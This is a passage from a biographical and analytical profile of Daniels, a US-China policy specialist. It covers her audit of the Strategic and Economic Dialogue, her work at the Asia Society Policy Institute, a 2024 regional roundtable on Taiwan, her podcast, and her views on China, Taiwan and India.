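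The last criticism, of engagement as a whole, is that by cooperating with China at all, the United States built up a dangerous rival, or in Daniels's phrase "its own Frankenstein's monster". A list of kept promises cannot refute this, because if the critics are right, some of the successes, such as a stronger Chinese economy, count as failures. Jasper challenges them to show how a militarised approach would have improved intellectual property rights in China. That is a fair question about one issue, but it doesn't settle whether engagement was worthwhile overall.

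### How far the evidence goes

Jasper acknowledges that the audit can show correlation but not causation, because there is no way to compare the Obama years with the same years without the S&ED. Some interviewees told the team that the State Department and the Treasury tended to credit the S&ED with results that owed nothing to it. The researchers had no way to correct for this, so they took the official statements at face value. Jasper considers it "a little bit irrelevant" whether a result came from the S&ED itself or from one of the smaller dialogues connected with it, because the team wanted to know whether dialogue works. But this choice makes the audit better evidence for steady diplomacy with China than for an annual gathering of several hundred officials.

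Relying on lists published by the governments probably also makes the record look better than it was. Governments publish what they agree on, so the hardest disputes are left out or described vaguely. Keeping a promise may also achieve little. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* reports that at the 2015 round the two sides called a bilateral investment treaty a high priority and pledged to exchange improved offers that September. They could keep that pledge by exchanging the offers, even though they never concluded the treaty.

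The audit covers the dialogue's benefits more fully than its costs. Kuo notes that it is presented as supplying the missing account of benefits, a reasonable aim when critics claim that there were none. But the announcement calls official dialogue "low-cost" without giving a figure for staff time or for any advantage that the United States gave away.

The audit came out days after Biden and Xi held their first phone call in seven months. A Chinese analyst in Lew's article called the idea of reviving the S&ED admirable but romantic, and Biden's treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, reportedly had no plans to resume the regular economic dialogue. Thornton thought Beijing would welcome more communication but would no longer accept being treated as America's student. She expected any successor to the S&ED to prepare for wider international meetings.

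### Proposed reforms and the talks of 2026

Daniels argued for a return to a regular process, but not to the S&ED in its old form. Her first proposal was to sort the published outcomes by type. The old lists gave a statement of principle the same weight as a signed agreement or a new project, so readers expected the same kind of progress from all of them and were often disappointed.

She also wanted a way to end dialogues that had stopped being useful, a problem almost every interviewee raised. She thought a regular review would gradually narrow the agenda to matters that needed State Department or Treasury attention. Her third proposal was to keep an up-to-date map of who handles what on each side. American and Chinese ministries do not match one to one, as the Antarctic case showed, and an official may not know that a colleague from another department is already talking to the same person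 in Beijing.

Ending unproductive dialogues would probably be the hardest proposal to carry out, since each dialogue has officials who value it and cancelling it could look like a diplomatic snub. Sorting the outcomes would take almost no effort and would make the next audit much easier.

By late 2026 the two governments were again holding regular official talks, mainly on trade. Chinese state media reported a first dialogue on AI during September's trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). They also reported the first meeting of a new trade council on November 13 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026)) and agricultural talks in Beijing later that month (Beijing Review's *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19,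 according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

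## Managing director at the Asia Society Policy Institute

### The move from the NCAFP

Daniels left the NCAFP for the Asia Society Policy Institute within a year of the audit's release. The date is approximate because no announcement of her appointment has been found. In November 2021 she was still with the NCAFP and observed its online meeting on Taiwan. Asia Society's event notice, *Playing with Fire* (2022), lists her as the institute's managing director and the moderator of a panel on August 11, 2022. Her portrait in the notice comes from a website folder labelled June 2022, which suggests that she had joined by that month.

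Daniels's predecessor was probably Debra Eisenman, though no source found states this. Eisenman had drawn up ASPI's first business and operations plans before it opened in 2013. According to an undated Asia Society announcement, apparently from about 2021, she became chief operating officer of the whole society while remaining managing director of ASPI. It would make sense for her to have later given up one of these two senior jobs. Daniels's title is also easy to confuse with that of Wendy Cutler, an ASPI vice president who was managing director of its Washington office in January 2024, when Daniels was managing director of the institute.

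### ASPI and her two posts

John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Asia Society in New York in 1956 to build understanding between Americans and Asians. The Asia Society Policy Institute (ASPI) is its policy arm. The institute's *About ASPI* describes it as a "think and do tank", meaning that it works with policymakers to put ideas into practice as well as publishing them. It covers security, trade, climate and technology.

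Daniels leads strategy and operations for ASPI's projects on security, climate change and trade. Her work covers a much wider field than it did at the NCAFP, and much of it is management. For example, when ASPI took on the former American climate negotiator Todd Stern and two other specialists, Daniels welcomed them on the institute's behalf.

Daniels does her own research in her other post, as a senior fellow at the Center for China Analysis. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, set up the center in 2022 while he was president of both the Asia Society and ASPI. The center promises an "inside-out" approach to China, which presumably means starting from the country's internal politics. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs lists her subjects as US-China diplomacy and its effects on the region, Taiwan, and strategies for dealing with North Korea.

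It is uncertain whether Daniels still holds either post. The last dated record of her as managing director is a podcast episode of January 22, 2026. A later episode, undated but released after February 9, gives her the same title and is billed as "her final episode" of the series. She may have been leaving only the podcast, or ASPI altogether. Rudd returned to lead the society and ASPI on March 31, an appointment the Asia Society (2026) had announced in January. No source found from after that date confirms whether Daniels stayed in either post.

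### Colleagues

Most evidence of Daniels working with particular colleagues comes from public discussions. Daniels moderated the August 2022 panel on the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker. China had responded to the visit with live-fire drills that simulated a blockade, and had cut off or suspended several dialogues with Washington, including military and climate talks. The panelists were Rudd, Daniel Russel, Orville Schell and an outside specialist, Bonnie Glaser. Russel, an ASPI vice president, had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia under Obama. Schell directs the Asia Society's separate Center on U.S.-China Relations, and Daniels moderated another discussion with him in March 2024, on China and the global order.

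Daniels joined a panel on Taiwan's January 2024 election with Simona Grano, Philippe Le Corre and Lyle Morris, all senior fellows at the Center for China Analysis, according to Asia Society's *Video Gallery*. She also recorded a podcast about the 2024 United Nations climate conference with Stern and Li Shuo, who runs ASPI's China Climate Hub. No research she co-wrote with any of these colleagues has been found.

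### The January 2024 roundtable on Taiwan

Lai Ching-te of the governing Democratic Progressive Party won Taiwan's presidential election on January 13, 2024. Twelve days later, ASPI held a private roundtable on how the region viewed the situation. Daniels's 2020 meetings on Taiwan had brought together people from the island, mainland China and the United States. Daniels explained in her report that the aim this time was to hear from policy specialists outside Washington, Beijing and Taipei, though Americans still took part alongside experts from Asia.

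Other countries have a lot at stake. One speaker pointed out that more than 250,000 Indonesians work in Taiwan and would need help if fighting broke out. The speaker was sure that no Indonesian government would actively discourage China from provocative action, because Indonesia puts good relations with China first. The speaker thought China would listen to Southeast Asia only if every member of ASEAN, the regional association, agreed on a statement, and considered that very unlikely.

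The most useful result was a disagreement about where the danger lay. The American participants concentrated on the military balance, Chinese politics and what Lai might do. The Asian participants worried more that the United States was drifting from its One China policy, under which it recognises the government in Beijing and keeps its ties with Taiwan unofficial. Some thought visits such as Pelosi's raised tensions unnecessarily. When the Americans asked about Lai, the Asian speakers deflected and pointed to encouraging signs, such as Lai's promise to govern under the constitution of the Republic of China, which treats Taiwan as part of one China, and Xi's statement to Biden that he had no timetable for using force. The Americans were gloomier because their Chinese contacts had indicated that Lai would have to reassure Beijing more than his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen, had, and they did not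 expect him to.

Asian participants from countries that China had pressured with military or paramilitary force over territory were more inclined to favour American deterrence, while the others put more weight on diplomacy. India was moving towards the first group. Its border dispute with China made it wonder whether gaining Taiwan would embolden Beijing in the Himalayas, and it wanted Taiwanese help securing its technology supply chain.

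Nobody at the meeting expected Washington or Beijing to choose war, and many thought Xi doubted that his army could win one. Participants worried more about accidents and miscalculation. One speaker described the danger of "preemptive compliance", in which Chinese officials compete to carry out what they believe Xi wants and take provocative steps that he never ordered. Better communication across the Strait would not fix this, because the misunderstanding is between Xi and his own officials.

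A year before Trump returned to office, the participants also judged that the United States was ahead of China in regional influence, "for now". They credited Biden's work on alliances and China's slowing economy. They thought even doubts about American reliability had helped, because nervous allies had begun to work more closely with one another.

Because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, the report attributes most of these opinions to unnamed speakers. It also doesn't give the number of participants, so "Asian participants" could mean a handful of people from two or three countries. A few statements have no speaker and are probably Daniels's own. The clearest example is the takeaway that the United States "should reflect on its agency" in keeping the peace. The discussion below it records only that Americans and Asians saw the risks differently, so the advice to Washington seems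 to be her conclusion. She also writes that Asian countries want to be free to work with both China and the United States. That is a broad claim to draw from a small meeting, but it is compatible with the disagreements she reports, since governments can differ on how to handle China and still not want to choose a side.

### Advice to Taiwan's new president

Daniels also contributed to ChinaFile's *Managing the Taiwan Election Aftermath*, a discussion among specialists published that same month. One comment is probably hers, judging by its argument and wording. Its insistence on "authoritative" communication also appears in her 2020 report, and its view that all three governments had reasons to want a quiet year also appears in the roundtable.

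The comment identifies two problems for Lai: his party had lost its majority in the legislature, and Beijing distrusted him too much for credible talks. It advises him to bring centrists or politicians close to the opposition into his cabinet to blunt partisan attacks, and to use the lull to explore how far his inaugural speech could go in conciliating Beijing. Meanwhile, Washington could quietly carry messages between the two sides at a very high level. The comment cites a meeting just before the election between Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Liu Jianchao, who ran the Chinese Communist Party's international department. It concedes that the meeting may not have prevented China's harsh statements or military exercises, but argues that it seems to have reduced misperceptions. It gives no evidence for this, and any would be hard to find without access to what the governments were thinking.

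The other contributors disagreed about what would help. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, wanted faster deliveries of defence equipment and larger stocks of food, medicine, munitions and energy on the island, so that Beijing would lose hope of forcing Taiwan to give in. Another contributor argued that Lai should consider acknowledging the 1992 Consensus, the disputed formula that there is one China, because Beijing would never talk without it. A third thought he should stay open to dialogue but reject any precondition that went against the interests of Taiwan's people. If the comment is hers, Daniels was trying to avoid this dispute over preconditions, since the two sides can pass messages through Washington without settling the formula first.

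### *Asia Inside Out*

Daniels hosted ASPI's main podcast, a series of long interviews. Her last episode was the 49th. Colleagues sometimes took her place, as when Russel interviewed the former national security adviser H.R. McMaster in February 2026.

In May 2025, Daniels interviewed Zichen Wang for the institute's series *Asia Inside Out*. Wang founded the newsletter *Pekingnology* and works at the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing. They spoke a month after Trump announced sweeping tariffs on what he called "Liberation Day", and discussed where US-China relations were heading and why contact between ordinary Americans and Chinese still mattered. In January 2026, she talked to Jeffrey Feltman, a former American ambassador to Lebanon, about the protests in Iran. The series also covered subjects outside her own research, including cybercrime in Southeast Asia, Myanmar's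 prisons and the history of the United Nations. For her final episode, she invited Cutler and Russel to discuss what was next for the United States, China and the world.

Several episodes were about artificial intelligence. In 2024 she interviewed two specialists from the United Nations University about how governments should regulate digital technology. In November 2025 she spoke to Wilson White, a Google vice president for government affairs, about the use of AI in public services across the Asia-Pacific, and soon afterwards to Leslie Teo of AI Singapore about Singapore's role in setting standards for Southeast Asia. No statement of her own views on AI, or on US-China talks about it, has been found.

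### Her views on China, Taiwan and India

Daniels thought relations between Washington and Beijing depended most on the two leaders. In December 2024, when Trump was reported to have invited Xi to his inauguration, she wrote on Bluesky that she doubted Xi would come. But she thought the two needed to meet early to set the tone for the next four years, because "no other channel will be authoritative enough for either side". Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, after months of rising tariffs, and agreed to a trade truce. This fits her argument, although both governments also had strong economic reasons for a truce.

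Her colleagues' work points to a drawback of relying on leaders. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Cutler and Russel warned in a briefing for the Asia Society Policy Institute that he tends to echo leaders he admires. They wrote that even a small change in his language on Taiwan would help China isolate and demoralise the island. A president's authority gives weight to his careless remarks as well as his assurances. After the summit, Cutler said it would have been heavy on atmosphere and light on substance unless more agreements followed. They were not replying to Daniels, and officials can still prepare carefully when leaders meet early.

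Daniels also doubted early on that the calm at the start of Trump's second term would last. In February 2025, weeks before the tariff fight began, she told The Wire China, a business magazine, that seemingly settled disputes could easily flare up again if Trump or his advisers saw value in using them as leverage.

In December 2024 Daniels argued in 9DashLine, an online magazine on the Indo-Pacific, that "downward pressure on the US-China relationship" would prevent a breakthrough between Taipei and Beijing for at least four years. Two years later, the prediction has held. Her explanation looks weaker, because Trump and Xi have met repeatedly and relations between their governments have become steadier, yet Taipei and Beijing are no closer to talking. The quarrel over the 1992 Consensus and Beijing's distrust of Lai may be enough to keep them apart, regardless of US-China relations.

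Miles Yu, who advised the State Department on China during Trump's first term, draws a more hopeful lesson from US-China rivalry. According to Focus Taiwan's *U.S.-China differences offer opportunity for Taiwan* (2026), he argued in October 2026 that the two powers' differences are too fundamental for them to resolve their major disputes easily, and that this gives Taiwan a chance to deepen its economic and security ties with Washington. Both could be right, since Yu is concerned with Taiwan's relations with the United States and Daniels with its relations with the mainland. They would probably disagree about whether closer ties with Washington make Taiwan safer. The Asian participants at Daniels's roundtable feared that stretching the unofficial US-Taiwan relationship would make the island less safe.

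Before Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Washington in February 2025, Daniels gave India modest advice in The Indian Express, writing that the two countries should look for areas "on the margins of both sides' ambitions" where their interests coincided. She also told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that Trump saw India as an important strategic partner. That view soon looked optimistic, as by September the Asia Society was advertising a discussion of "India-U.S. tensions".

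North Korea is the largest gap in the known record of her work at ASPI. Her biography lists it among her research subjects, and in October 2023 she argued in a USA Today article that sanctions needed an overhaul, but there is no known signed article or quoted comment by her specifically on North Korea from her years there.
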